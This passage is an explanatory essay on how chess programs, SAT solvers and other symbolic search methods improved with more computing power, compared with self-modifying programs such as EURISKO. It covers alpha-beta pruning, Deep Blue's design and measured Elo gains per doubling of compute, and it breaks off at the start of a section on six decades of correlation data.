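# How Symbolic Search Methods Improved with More Computing Power, Compared with Self-Modifying Programs

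## What it means for a program to improve with more computing power

Symbolic artificial intelligence programs use rules that a person can read to work on explicit symbols, such as chess positions, logical formulas or lines of code. Many of their successes came from search. Chess programs, solvers for logical formulas, theorem provers and genetic programming (which breeds programs by mutation and selection) all became much stronger as computers got faster. A few researchers also wrote programs that could inspect and rewrite their own methods, including EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat described in *EURISKO* (1983). Those programs did not make similar progress. It helps to know what a program does with extra computing power, and how to measure the benefit, before asking whether computing power explains the difference.

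### Search and evaluation

Search means generating candidates and testing them until one is good enough. For example, a program can try the four ways of making A and B true or false until it finds the one that makes the formula "(A or B) and not A" true, which is A false and B true. The candidates here are assignments of truth values. In chess they are moves, in theorem proving steps of a proof, and in genetic programming whole programs.

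An evaluation is any procedure that judges a candidate, and some are exact. In the game of Nim, two players take turns removing matches from piles. A program can judge a position by writing the size of each pile in binary, one under the other, and counting the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against correct play. Piles of 1, 2 and 3 matches (01, 10 and 11) give two ones in each column, so the player about to move will lose that position against correct play.

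Nobody knows a formula of this kind for chess. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon proposed an approximate score instead: 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for weak pawns and the number of available moves. The program adds up White's points and subtracts Black's.

A Nim program with the exact rule needs to look only one move ahead, so a faster computer would not improve its play. A chess program gains from looking further ahead because its score for a position is often wrong. In Shannon's example of a queen exchange, White has just captured Black's queen, and a count of the pieces puts White a queen ahead, although Black is about to recapture. A program that looks one move further avoids this mistake with the same scoring formula.

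The program chooses a move by working backwards from the scores. In a small example of Shannon's, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, so there are nine positions to score. If Black picks whichever reply is worst for White, White's three moves are worth +1, −7 and −6, and White plays the one worth +1.

### Why each further level costs more

The branching factor, b, is the average number of options at each step. In games, a ply is one move by one player. A tree d plies deep has about b^d leaves, the positions on its bottom level. Nearly all the computation goes to the leaves, which make up about 97% of the tree's positions when b is 30.

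A typical chess position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by White and one by Black give roughly a thousand possibilities. Shannon estimated that a game of 40 moves on each side has 10^120 variations, and a machine checking one per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to go through them. Practical programs therefore stop at some fixed depth and apply the approximate score there. Even a tree of 10 plies has 30^10 leaves, or about 6 × 10^14. *Combinatoric Explosion*, a teaching page from the University of Texas, calculates that a computer examining one position per microsecond would take over 18 years to search it.

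The same formula gives the value of a faster computer. A budget of N evaluations reaches the depth d at which b^d = N, so d = log N / log b. With k times as much computing power the depth becomes

log(kN) / log b = d + log k / log b.

The gain, log k / log b, is the same however deep the search already went.

Suppose a program evaluates a million positions a second, has three minutes for each move, and considers 30 moves in every position. It can evaluate 180 million positions, enough to search five plies (30^5, or about 24 million) but not six (729 million). A computer 1,000 times as fast could evaluate 180 billion, enough for seven plies (about 22 billion) but not eight (656 billion). This gain of two plies agrees with the formula log 1,000 / log 30, which is about 2.03. By the same formula, doubling the speed adds about a fifth of a ply. A ten-ply search would take the original computer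 over 18 years, and finishing it in three minutes would require a computer over three million times as fast.

The computing power used by chess programs grew by about 38% a year between 1957 and 2019, according to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022). At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes about 21 years.

Lowering the branching factor is a much faster way to search deeper. If a rule let the program skip most moves but never the best one, so that b fell from 30 to 6, the original computer could search ten plies in its three minutes, because 6^10 is only about 60 million. Later hardware would also help more, since a thousandfold speedup would add 3.9 plies instead of two. The rule itself takes time to run, however, and if it takes too long the gain disappears.

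Some writers have drawn a pessimistic conclusion about self-improving programs from this arithmetic. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) presents their argument as one of several positions in a wider debate. Because most search spaces are exponentially large, an amount of work w spent on self-improvement yields a gain of only about log(w). If the program puts that gain back into self-improvement, it gets log(w + log(w)), which is hardly more. With w at one million, both values are about 13.8, and they differ only in the fifth decimal place. The argument assumes that an improvement acts like a little extra work. But an improvement that lowers b changes the other part of the formula and can be worth more than decades of faster hardware, which is a good reason to want programs that improve their own methods.

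This arithmetic counts only the levels of a search tree. How many more games a program wins by searching one ply deeper, or how many more theorems it proves with one extra step, differs from one field to another, and genetic programming does not search a tree level by level. Returns to compute, meaning the gain in results when the same program gets more operations, therefore have to be measured.

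### Object level, metalevel and reflective systems

A program that works on its own methods needs a second layer of reasoning. Cox and Raja (2008), in *Metareasoning*, distinguish a ground level, where an agent acts in the world; an object level, where it reasons about what to do; and a metalevel, where it monitors and controls that reasoning. Their basic example is a planner that always has a best plan so far and can keep improving it. It works out the plan at the object level. At the metalevel, it weighs the expected benefit of more planning against the harm of delay, then either keeps planning or acts on the plan it has.

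By this definition, much ordinary search already has a metalevel. *Review of Metareasoning*, a review of a 2011 collection of papers edited by Cox and Raja, gives the example of Deep Thought, a chess program that preceded IBM's Deep Blue. Deep Thought selected certain positions in its tree to search more deeply than the rest. The moves on the board are the ground level, the evaluation of the tree is the object level, and the choice of where to search deeper is the metalevel, though hardly anyone calls this metareasoning. Anyone who contrasts "search" programs with "metalevel" programs therefore has to specify which group includes programs like Deep Thought.

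*Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection* (Maes, 1987) defines a reflective system as one that contains a representation of itself that is causally connected to what it represents. In Maes's example of a robot arm, pushing the arm changes the coordinates stored in the program, and if the program changes the coordinates, the arm moves. A reflective system is linked to its description of itself in the same way, so editing the description changes how the program behaves.

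Maes gives the example of a rule about rules, which prints the highest-priority rule in a situation and the data that match its conditions. In a language without reflection, the programmer would have to alter the interpreter or rewrite every rule to get the same printout. This rule only prints information, but others can make changes, and EURISKO could edit its own main control loop, which was stored as data. Deep Thought was not reflective. It had a metalevel procedure for choosing which positions to search more deeply, but that procedure was a fixed part of the program.

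### Three comparisons of hardware and software

People who say that a kind of program "improved with computing power" may have any of three comparisons in mind:

- an old program on new hardware, set against the same program on old hardware;
- a new program on old hardware, set against an old program on the same hardware;
- each year's program on that year's hardware, followed over time.

Only running an old program on new hardware isolates the effect of more computing power, because the computer is then the only thing that changes. Running a new program on old hardware measures progress in software. A series that tracks each year's program on that year's hardware combines both effects.

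SAT is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran three old solvers and three newer ones on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer, a rare case in which every combination was tested. Each solver was given 200 formulas, with a limit of 900 seconds for each. The table gives the number of formulas each solver finished.

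| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Three solvers from 2003 | 38, 43, 43 | 71, 96, 105 |
| Three solvers from 2016–2019 | 105, 100, 72 | 188, 184, 187 |

The top row shows returns to compute, with the same old solvers finishing about twice as many formulas on the newer machine. The left column shows that better algorithms had about as large an effect on the same computer. The top left and bottom right cells alone would show that results more than quadrupled, but not how much of the gain came from the newer machine and how much from better algorithms.

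Even with all four cells, the gains cannot be divided cleanly between hardware and algorithms. On the newer computer, the old solvers each solved 33 to 62 more formulas, and the new solvers 83 to 115 more. As ratios, the gains were similar, with both groups solving roughly 1.8 to 2.6 times as many formulas as before. The new solvers also had little room for further gains, since they left at most 16 of the 200 formulas unsolved. The benefit of more computing power therefore depends on the program and on whether gains are measured in extra formulas or as ratios. Fichte and colleagues say that hardware and algorithms cannot be separated entirely, since programmers write software to suit the machines they have.

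Long histories of a field usually compare programs that each ran on the hardware of their time. Thompson and colleagues did this for chess, using the Elo scale, on which a lead of 400 points means expected odds of about 10 to 1. Ten times more computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points, and differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in strength. This is a correlation, and the programs also differed in their algorithms. Programmers improved their methods over the same decades that computers got faster, so the 88% includes the effect of any improvement in methods that kept pace with the hardware.

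Other studies try to separate the gains from hardware and software afterwards. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that Grace's 2013 survey took published estimates of how much doubling the hardware improved play in chess and Go, and attributed all remaining progress to software. Across several fields, Grace estimated the gains from algorithms at roughly 50 to 100% of the gains from hardware, and advised treating the estimates as optimistic. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reports that Koch and colleagues measured running time in linear programming, a standard method of optimisation. They found a 20-fold speedup from hardware and a 9-fold speedup from algorithms, which multiply to give a 180-fold speedup. For the harder problems in which some variables must be whole numbers, algorithms contributed a 50-fold speedup and the total was 1,000-fold.

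Paul Christiano, in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), distinguishes software that is better on any machine from software that is better only because it suits a large one. He proposed two matches to tell these apart. The first measures how little computing power a new engine needs to beat an old engine running on the old engine's original hardware. The second measures how much computing power an old engine needs to match a new engine running on modern hardware. If the ratio of the old engine's computing power to the new engine's is far larger in the second match than in the first, much of the apparent progress in software was adaptation to bigger computers. Likewise, a design that looked hopeless on a small computer may only have needed a larger one.

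Useful tests of old programs on new hardware are hard to run. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) reports a match on a modern computer between the 1990s program Rebel 6 and a current version of the engine Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, which shows a large gap but gives little indication of its size. A narrower test comparing two versions of Stockfish gave a more precise measure. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times more computing power to match Stockfish 13, from 2021, while computers at a comparable price became only about eight times faster over the same period.

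### The claim under test

The claim is that more computing power helps generic search but not hand-built metalevel designs. A generic search program applies one fixed procedure for generating and testing candidates. In a hand-built metalevel design, the author wrote both a representation of the program's own methods and the rules for revising them. The claim is closely related to Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the view that general methods that exploit computation outperform methods built on human knowledge in the long run.

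The best evidence that symbolic search methods improve with more computing power would be unaltered programs that kept improving over many doublings of computing power, in several unrelated fields. Programs that levelled off until someone gave them a better evaluation function would count against this claim. So would a finding that most of the historical progress came from new algorithms, particularly if those algorithms were hand-built ways of controlling the search.

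The other half of the claim can be tested just as directly by giving EURISKO, or a program like it, a thousand times more operations without editing its code. Flat results would support the claim, and rising results would count against it. Without such a run, the end of a line of research is weak evidence, since projects also end when the money runs out or the author moves on. Indirect evidence can partly substitute for the run. Measurements showing that the computing time spent on metalevel reasoning grows faster than the time it saves would favour the claim, while a program that revises its own methods and keeps improving as it gets more computing time would be a counterexample.

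Even if search programs improved more with computing power than self-modifying programs did, self-modification may not be the reason. A program can quickly check whether an assignment satisfies a formula or whether a proof step is valid, but it may have to use a new rule of thumb for a long time to judge it, and even then the judgment may be doubtful. If search programs had quick, reliable evaluations and self-modifying programs lacked them, that could explain the difference even if self-modification did no harm. To separate the two explanations, it would help to study programs that revise their own methods against a benchmark that scores every change, and generic search in fields where judging a candidate is slow or unreliable.

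## Selective and full-width search in chess, from Shannon to Deep Blue

Chess is the usual example of generic search beating hand-built guidance. Programs can skip moves in several ways, with very different risks. One of these, alpha-beta pruning, never changes the result of the search. The common account is therefore only partly right. In that account, early programs examined a few promising moves, as people do, and lost to later programs that used faster computers to examine every move.

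### Minimax and alpha-beta

Minimax is the name for working backwards from the scores, as in Shannon's example of three moves for White and three replies to each. It scores all nine final positions. Suppose the scores, from White's side, are these:

| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| B | −7 | +5 | 0 | −7 |
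| C | −6 | +2 | +8 | −6 |

The program examines A first and finds that White can secure +1. The first reply to B gives −7, so B is worth at most −7 to White. That is already worse than A, so the program skips the other two replies to B. It drops C after one reply for the same reason. It scores five positions instead of nine and chooses the same move.

This method is called alpha-beta pruning. Alpha is the best score found so far for the program's side, here +1. In deeper trees, the program also keeps beta, the best score found so far for the opponent, and it stops searching a position as soon as it finds a reply that would make either player avoid that position.

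The saving depends on the order of the moves. If the program examines B, then C, then A, it has to score all nine positions. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, gives the size of the tree in the best case, where the program always tries the best move first. With b moves in each position and a depth of d plies, the number of leaves is

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1,

where the brackets round d/2 up and down. For the small tree this is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. Hsu (1999), who designed the chips for IBM's Deep Blue, explains why the exponent is halved. One good answer is enough to refute a bad move, but the program must check every response to that answer to be sure that it works. The levels of the tree therefore alternate between one move and all moves, and only half of them multiply the work.

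At its best, alpha-beta cuts a ten-ply search with 30 moves per position from about 590 trillion leaves to 49 million. The computer in the earlier example, evaluating a million positions a second, would need 49 seconds instead of 18 years. In this best case, the effective branching factor falls from 30 to its square root, about 5.5. A computer a thousand times faster then gains four plies instead of two, so alpha-beta doubled the depth that later hardware could add.

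### Shannon's type A and type B

Shannon's 1950 paper appeared before alpha-beta pruning was known, and its calculations count every leaf of the search tree. What Shannon called a type A program examines all moves to a fixed depth. Three moves by each side lead to about 10^9 positions. Even at one microsecond per position, which Shannon considered very optimistic, the program would need more than 16 minutes for each move and 10 hours for its half of a 40-move game. It would also play badly, because it would look only three moves ahead and might stop in the middle of an exchange of pieces. By contrast, in an experiment by Adriaan de Groot that Shannon cited, a master thinking aloud considered 16 lines of play and 44 positions in total.

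Shannon therefore preferred a type B program, which differs from type A in two ways:

- It follows each line until the position is quiet. Roughly, this means that nobody is in check and no piece faces a cheaper attacker or more attackers than it has defenders. Shannon suggested a minimum of two moves and a maximum of about ten.
- It rates each move before exploring it and drops those with low ratings, applying a stricter standard at greater depth. Checks, captures and attacking moves get high ratings.

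Shannon warned that the rating should not eliminate moves that only look bad at first sight. A move that leaves a piece open to capture is sometimes very strong, because the opponent cannot safely take the piece.

Alpha-beta removed much of the arithmetical argument for leaving some moves unexamined. With perfect move ordering, a search of three moves by each side examines about 54,000 positions instead of 10^9, and would take a twentieth of a second on Shannon's imaginary machine. Real programs order moves imperfectly and so examine more positions, but considering every move took far less computation than it had appeared to in 1950.

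### The early selective programs

Chess programs on the computers of the 1950s had to drop moves to run in a practical amount of time. Around 1957, Alex Bernstein and colleagues at IBM wrote what History of Information describes as the first complete chess program. It considered the seven most plausible moves in each position and looked four plies ahead, which took about eight minutes on an IBM 704, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. Seven moves over four plies give 2,401 lines of play. All 30 moves would give 810,000, and at the same speed, choosing one move would have taken 45 hours. In the best case, alpha-beta examines 1,799 positions to cover all 30 moves, fewer than Bernstein's program examined for seven.

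Later programs varied the number of moves they considered with the depth of the search. Mac Hack, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), considered up to 15 moves at each of the first two plies, 9 at each of the next two and 7 after that, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Type B Strategy*. The Kotok–McCarthy program, written by MIT students, considered up to 4 moves at the first ply, 3 at the second, 2 at each of the third and fourth, and 1 at each ply after that, so it followed at most 48 lines beyond the fourth ply.

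Such limits may make the program discard the move that matters. If a filter keeps the right move 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it keeps every right move in an eight-ply line only 66% of the time. Errors near the start of the line do the most damage. If the program discards the winning move at the first ply, a computer a thousand times as fast will search more deeply beneath the remaining moves and still never find the win. Searching further ahead can correct a mistake in the evaluation function but cannot recover a discarded move, so these errors limit how much the program can gain from more computing power.

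### Why Chess 4.x examined every move

In 1968, Larry Atkin and Keith Gorlen began writing the program that changed most people's minds at Northwestern University, and David Slate joined them the following year. The program searched selectively up to version 3.6 and won the first three North American computer championships, from 1970 to 1972. Its developers still disliked this approach. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Chess (Program)* quotes their explanation that a primitive evaluation function both scored the final positions and picked the "best-n" moves to explore. The filter therefore made the same errors that looking ahead is supposed to correct. A queen sacrifice that forces checkmate four plies later first appears as a loss of nine points, so a filter based on that score is likely to drop it before the search reaches the checkmate.

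In 1973 Slate and Atkin rewrote the program and, in their words, "dumped selective searching in favor of full-width searching". A full-width search considers every legal move down to some depth, except those that alpha-beta proves irrelevant. The rewritten program, Chess 4.0, won that year's championship a few months later, and Chess 4.6 won the world computer championship in 1977.

These victories do not show how much full-width search itself helped, because the rewrite also made the program easier to modify and its later versions ran on faster Control Data computers. Chess 4.0 also lost a game in 1974 to Chaos, a selective program. But other programmers also came to prefer full-width search. Marsland reports that Cray Blitz, the 1983 world champion, began as a selective program. Its programmers found that the time saved by discarding moves was often not worth the risk, and a faster computer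 allowed them to stop discarding moves. In 1980 Belle, a full-width machine, beat Chaos convincingly in a playoff for the world title. Marsland called this perhaps the best evidence so far that deeper search makes up for a lack of chess knowledge, although a single playoff is a small sample.

Three techniques made full-width search practical. The first, iterative deepening, searches to one ply, then starts again and searches to two, then three, until time runs out. If each search takes six times as long as the one before, all the earlier searches together add only about 20% to the time of the last one. They also show which moves to try first in the next search, and alpha-beta depends on good move ordering. Marsland notes that early experimenters were surprised to find the whole series often faster than a single search to the same depth.

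That gain depends on a transposition table, a large memory of positions the program has already searched. Different orders of the same moves often lead to the same position, and the program can reuse the earlier result if that search went deep enough. Otherwise, it can still try the stored best move first. To find an entry quickly, the program uses a key built from 768 random numbers, one for each combination of piece type and square. It combines the numbers for the pieces on the board with "exclusive or", an operation that cancels itself when repeated. After an ordinary move, it updates the key by removing the number for the old square and adding the one for the new square.

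Quiescence search deals with exchanges that are still under way at the depth limit. In the simplest version, the program keeps examining captures beyond that limit, and at each step the side to move may either capture or accept the current score. Hsu cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search matched one without it that searched four plies deeper. Quiescence search usually multiplies the number of positions examined by two to four, whereas four more plies can multiply it by a thousand.

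Quiescence search is the part of Shannon's type B strategy that follows lines of play until they reach quiet positions. Chess 4.x and its successors no longer filtered out moves near the top of the tree, but they were still highly selective at the bottom.

### Botvinnik's PIONEER

Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion, took the opposite course. From 1970 he led a Soviet team working on PIONEER, a program meant to choose moves by reasoning about plans. Reznitsky and Chudakoff, two members of the team, describe the program as an attempt to follow chess masters' techniques for scoring positions, ordering moves and cutting off lines of play.

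The basic unit was a trajectory, the path by which a piece could reach a target. A zone combined an attacking piece's trajectory with those of enemy pieces that could block or fight the attack in time, and those of friendly pieces that could help against the defenders. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Pioneer* explains that the program pruned every branch that could not reach a goal in time. For example, it could ignore a defence that needed three moves to stop an attack that would succeed in two. The aim was an extremely narrow but very deep search tree.

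The team never completed the chess program. Botvinnik published its analysis of selected positions, but it never played a full game in public, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Mikhail Botvinnik*. In the preface to the English edition of *Computers in Chess*, Botvinnik (1984) blamed the difficulty of the problem, the mathematicians' disenchantment and, above all, a shortage of computer time. The team did finish a related program, PIONEER-2, within a few months. It planned monthly repairs for power stations in central Russia, and *Computers in Chess* reports that it produced a schedule in 40 seconds on a medium-speed computer.

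PIONEER is thus weak evidence that planning methods gain nothing from computing power, since its designer said it had too little, but it does show a practical weakness of the approach. A full-width program can play legal chess with a crude evaluation, so its developers can enter it in tournaments and fix whatever goes wrong. PIONEER needed a working theory of trajectories and zones before it could play a game, so its team had no comparable record of wins and losses to learn from.

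### From Belle to Deep Blue

The full-width programmers put their effort into speed. Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built Belle at Bell Laboratories with special circuits for handling and evaluating positions, and in 1983 it became the first machine to earn a United States master rating. Hsu then designed a single chip that generated moves in a similar way, first for ChipTest and Deep Thought at Carnegie Mellon University and later for IBM. One of his original goals was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran perhaps a thousand times faster.

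*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) gives the figures for the machines that followed. The last column shows the number of groups of chess features in each machine's evaluation hardware.

| Machine | First played | Chess processors | Positions per second | Feature groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChipTest | 1986 | 1 | 50,000 | 1 |
| Deep Thought | 1988 | 2–6 | 700,000–2 million | 4 |
| Deep Thought 2 | 1991 | 14–24 | 4–7 million | 4 |
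| Deep Blue, first version | 1996 | 216 | 50–100 million | 32 |
| Deep Blue, second version | 1997 | 480 | 100–200 million | 38 |

Search speed grew at least two-thousandfold in eleven years, but the evaluation function also became far more elaborate, so the improvement across the series reflects both more computing power and more chess knowledge.

The 1997 version of Deep Blue divided each search into layers. In a 12-ply search, one general-purpose processor handled the first four plies, which produced about a thousand positions. Thirty processors searched those positions four plies deeper, and the 480 chess chips finished the last four plies and the quiescence search. Each chip contained an 8 × 8 grid of circuits, one for each square of the board, that worked out all the legal moves at once. Hsu estimated that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do a chip's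 work on one position.

Together the chips could in theory examine about a billion positions a second, but in the longer searches of the 1997 match the machine averaged 126 million. Alpha-beta is hard to divide among processors, because the result for one move determines which others the program can skip. Campbell and colleagues estimated from indirect evidence that the full machine ran at about 8% efficiency in tactical positions and 12% in quiet ones. By that estimate, the 480 chips did as much useful work as roughly 40 to 60 chips running at full efficiency.

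Deep Blue's evaluation function recognised about 8,000 features, from a particular piece on a particular square to complex judgments of king safety. One feature applied to a rook on a column blocked by a pawn of its own side. A rook usually gains little from such a column, but the function gave the column about half the value of an open one if the pawn could leave it by capturing an enemy pawn. Campbell and colleagues say this feature was critically important in the second game of the 1997 match.

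Deep Blue evaluated positions in hardware, which changed the usual trade-off between speed and knowledge. In an ordinary program, each new feature slows the search, so a better evaluation can make the program weaker. On Deep Blue's chips, evaluation took the same time no matter how many of the built-in features the team used. But the team could not add features to a finished chip, and it had to set thousands of weights, most of them by hand. Shannon had suggested a higher-level program that would adjust the weights based on the results of games, but he considered the available methods impractical. Deep Blue's team used automatic analysis in only two cases. One tool identified features whose weights would not settle, and another showed that the weights for pawns sheltering the king were too low, so the team raised them.

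### How Deep Blue chose where to look deeper

Deep Blue's designers built it to search some lines of play much deeper than others. Its predecessor, Deep Thought, had lost to Mike Valvo in a correspondence match, where players have days for each move, and Valvo had clearly looked further ahead. The team concluded that strong players could calculate some lines more deeply than any uniform search could. Deep Blue therefore examined every move to a minimum depth, which its designers called insurance against simple errors, and went much deeper where one player's moves forced the other's replies.

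The program could not extend every forcing line, because the search would never end. Instead, it gave each player credit that accumulated along a line of play. A player gained credit, in steps of a quarter of a ply, for a move much better than all its alternatives, and could also gain it for replying to a serious threat. To detect a threat, the program let one side pass and checked whether that side then lost quickly. When a player's credit passed two plies, the program used some of it to deepen the search and subtracted an equal amount from the other player's credit. A credit of 2.5 plies, for example, extended the search by one ply. A series of forced moves therefore made the search much deeper, though a single one changed little.

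In three minutes, Deep Blue reached an average full-width depth of 12.2 plies, while forcing lines could run to about 40. Campbell and colleagues found that these extensions typically reduced full-width depth by two plies. At alpha-beta's best-case rate, searching two plies deeper takes 30 times as much computing time. By this rough estimate, Deep Blue spent over 90% of its computing time on lines that hand-written rules had selected.

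Those rules could be slow without much reducing the overall speed, because most of them ran near the top of the tree. Software controlled about two-thirds of the search depth but handled less than 1% of the positions. Like Deep Thought's method of choosing positions, these rules were a metalevel inside a search program. People had designed them, they took a lot of computation per position, and they became more useful as the hardware below them got faster.

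### Did brute force win?

Hsu did not think that speed was enough. In 1984 the chess master David Levy had beaten Cray Blitz 4–0 by exploiting typical computer weaknesses, although the two were of comparable strength. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, did much the same to Deep Blue in 1996, winning the last two games to take the match 4–2. The IBM team then judged the search good enough and spent most of its time before the rematch on the evaluation function. Deep Blue won the 1997 rematch 3.5–2.5. The number of chips had also more than doubled, although doubling the speed adds only about 0.4 plies to the search depth at alpha-beta's best-case rate. Six games are too few to show how much each change contributed.

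Later programs became more selective still. One of their main methods is null-move pruning, in which the program lets the side to move pass and then searches the resulting position to a reduced depth. If that side still stands better than the opponent would allow, a real move would almost certainly do at least as well, and the program stops searching the position. The reasoning fails in zugzwang, where a player would be better off not moving. Another method, late-move reduction, searches moves near the end of the ordered list less deeply, but searches a move again at full depth if it turns out better than expected. Deep Blue did not use null-move pruning because its designers had seen too little evidence for it. By 2001 they thought that pruning might have improved the machine significantly.

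Programmers disagree about whether to call this brute force. In the forum discussion *New Search Method(s)*, one participant wrote that alpha-beta with these additions is far from brute force, and the engine author Tord Romstad replied that the term is a fair description. Another participant argued that a program is selective if it discards moves with much less work than a normal search would take, even if it uses search to choose which ones to discard. By that definition, modern engines are highly selective.

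Programmers abandoned the early filter, which kept a fixed number of moves based on a quick judgment and never examined the rest. They continued to search captures and forcing lines more deeply throughout, in quiescence search and then in Deep Blue's extensions. Later programs again skipped unpromising moves, but identified them with a shallow search instead of a quick judgment. Iterative deepening also repeats this test at greater depth as time allows, so a move wrongly skipped at ten plies may pass at fourteen. More computing power can therefore correct many of the new methods' mistakes, unlike those of Bernstein's filter. Programmers can also check whether a pruning rule helps by playing large numbers of games with and without it. The *Modern Chess AI Whitepaper* (2026) describes today's engines as combining broad tactical coverage with extensive selectivity, which their developers validate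 by testing at scale.

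## How much chess strength each doubling of compute bought

The strength a chess program gains from more compute is unusually easy to measure, because two copies of the same program can play each other with different amounts of computation. Ken Thompson did this with Belle in the late 1970s. One copy searched P plies and the other P + 1, for every P from 3 to 8, and each pair played 20 games.

### The Belle experiments

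The three-ply copy scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply copy, and the four-ply copy scored 5.5 against the five-ply copy. A formula in Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* turns such scores into Elo differences. A player rated x points above an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−x/400))

of the available points. A score of 16 out of 20 therefore corresponds to a lead of about 240 points, and 14.5 out of 20 to about 170. Twenty games are very few, however. The standard error is up to two points, so luck could account for the whole difference between the two results. In a larger experiment soon afterwards, Thompson had every copy from four to nine plies play 20 games against every other.

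The computer chess researcher Monty Newborn had suggested that a full-width program gains 100 points each time its speed doubles. To compare this with Thompson's results, doublings have to be converted into plies. With a branching factor of 5.5, about the best that alpha-beta can achieve in chess, a doubling adds

log 2 / log 5.5 ≈ 0.41 plies.

If a ply is worth 250 points, a doubling of compute, which adds 0.41 of a ply, is worth about 100. Belle's results fitted this rate between four and six plies. At greater depths its ratings rose more slowly than predicted, and the gains began to shrink above about 2000 points, the level of a strong club player.

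In a 2005 interview, Thompson recalled a rough estimate from the early 1980s that a program searching 12 or 13 plies could compete for the world title. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, at about that depth in 1997, though its deeper search of forcing lines and richer evaluation function also helped.

For years it was unclear whether the gains shrank with depth. *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) reported that in several experiments a chess program searching one ply deeper than its opponent kept scoring about 80%, although the benefit of an extra ply fell in Othello and checkers. Junghanns and colleagues argued that it fell in chess too. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) tested this with 17,150 games between copies of the engine Fritz 6, at depths from 5 to 12 plies. With at least 1,050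 games in each match, it showed diminishing returns with 95% confidence.

### The curve for later engines

By the 1990s, the usual estimate for a doubling on a personal computer was lower than Newborn's. The *Adjustment Table for PC Processors* (1995), based on estimates by the computer chess expert Larry Kaufman, put it at 70 to 80 points, with smaller gains for stronger programs. A test of the 2013 engine Houdini 3 followed the decline over eleven successive doublings. These are some of the results:

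| Positions searched per move | Elo gained by doubling |
|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 237 |
| 64,000 to 128,000 | 156 |
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 134 |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 115 |
| 2 million to 4 million | 79 |

The eleven doublings added 1,920 points in total. The gain from a doubling roughly halved each time the starting budget grew 32-fold, from 303 points to 156 to 79. If it kept halving at that rate, all further doublings combined would add only about 530 points. This figure is extrapolated from a single engine, but it shows how different the curve is from a constant gain of 100 points per doubling.

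Stockfish shows the same decline, although the size of the decline is less certain. Stockfish 8, from 2016, lost only 14 points when its time limit was cut from 90 seconds to 45, but that match had just 100 games, too few to distinguish 14 points from zero or from 50. Ed Schröder, who wrote Rebel, published longer matches for Stockfish 9 in rebel13.nl's *Experiments*. Doubling the time was worth 109 points when each side had 15 seconds for 40 moves, 83 points at one minute, 66 at two minutes and 45 at 20 minutes. The 20-minute match had only 100 games, but each setting from 15 seconds to two minutes had at least 500.

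Doubling the compute now adds more depth than it did for Belle, but each extra ply adds less strength. *Useful data*, a collection of measurements by the Stockfish project, records a search from the starting position in which Stockfish 9 examined about 1.4 times as many positions for each further ply between depths 20 and 30. Doubling the time therefore added about two plies, compared with 0.4 for Belle. In Schröder's matches at those depths, one more ply added about 31 points on average, so two added about 62, which is close to the gain Schröder measured directly by doubling the time.

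The gain also depends on whether the extra computing power comes as more time or more processors. In one-minute games, Stockfish gained 218 points from eight times as much time, or 73 per doubling, and 179 from using eight processor threads instead of one. Dividing the search among processors still wastes some work, though much less than it did on Deep Blue.

### Separating hardware from software

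These experiments hold the program fixed and vary its computing power. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) estimated how much hardware a modern program needs to reach an older standard of play. Hippke limited the number of positions Stockfish 8 could search, rated the limited versions through games against each other and against older engines, and matched each limit to the computers of a particular year. Stockfish 8 fell to 2850 points, about Garry Kasparov's level in 1997, at roughly the speed of a 100 MHz Intel 486, a desktop processor from 1994.

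On a 1995 Pentium of similar speed, Stockfish 8 searches about 6,200 positions a second. Deep Blue averaged 126 million in its 1997 match, about 20,000 times as many. Hippke estimated that modern software's advantage was worth 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, or about ten years of hardware progress. The estimate is weakened because Hippke did not run the games on a real 486 and gave the slowed-down program as much memory as the fast one. The year assigned to each speed could also be off by up to two years. But Hippke thought the computing power could be off by at most 50%, which is small compared with a factor of several hundred.

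The opposite experiment, Rebel 6 on a modern computer, produced no rating because Rebel lost every game. On a 1990s computer, Rebel was already rated 1,129 points below Stockfish 13, a gap at which even a draw is rare. Slowing Stockfish until the games became even would have produced a result but repeated the 486 experiment.

The comparison between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 avoided this problem because the two versions were closer in strength. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computing power, or five doublings, to match Stockfish 13, while the computing power of affordable hardware doubled three times over the same period. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* also measured how much Stockfish 3 gained from those three doublings, which was 189 points. On an independent rating list the two versions were 379 points apart, so hardware would account for half the gap. In the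 Stockfish project's own tests, which pit versions of the engine against each other and exaggerate differences, the gap was 631 points, and hardware would account for 30% of it. All the games lasted 30 seconds or less, and Hippke assumed, but did not test, that longer games would give similar results.

### The correlation over six decades

The historical record gives a steadier figure. Thompson and colleagues (this is the economist Neil Thompson, not the builder of Belle) fitted a straight line to 31 observations of chess programs between 1957 and 2019:

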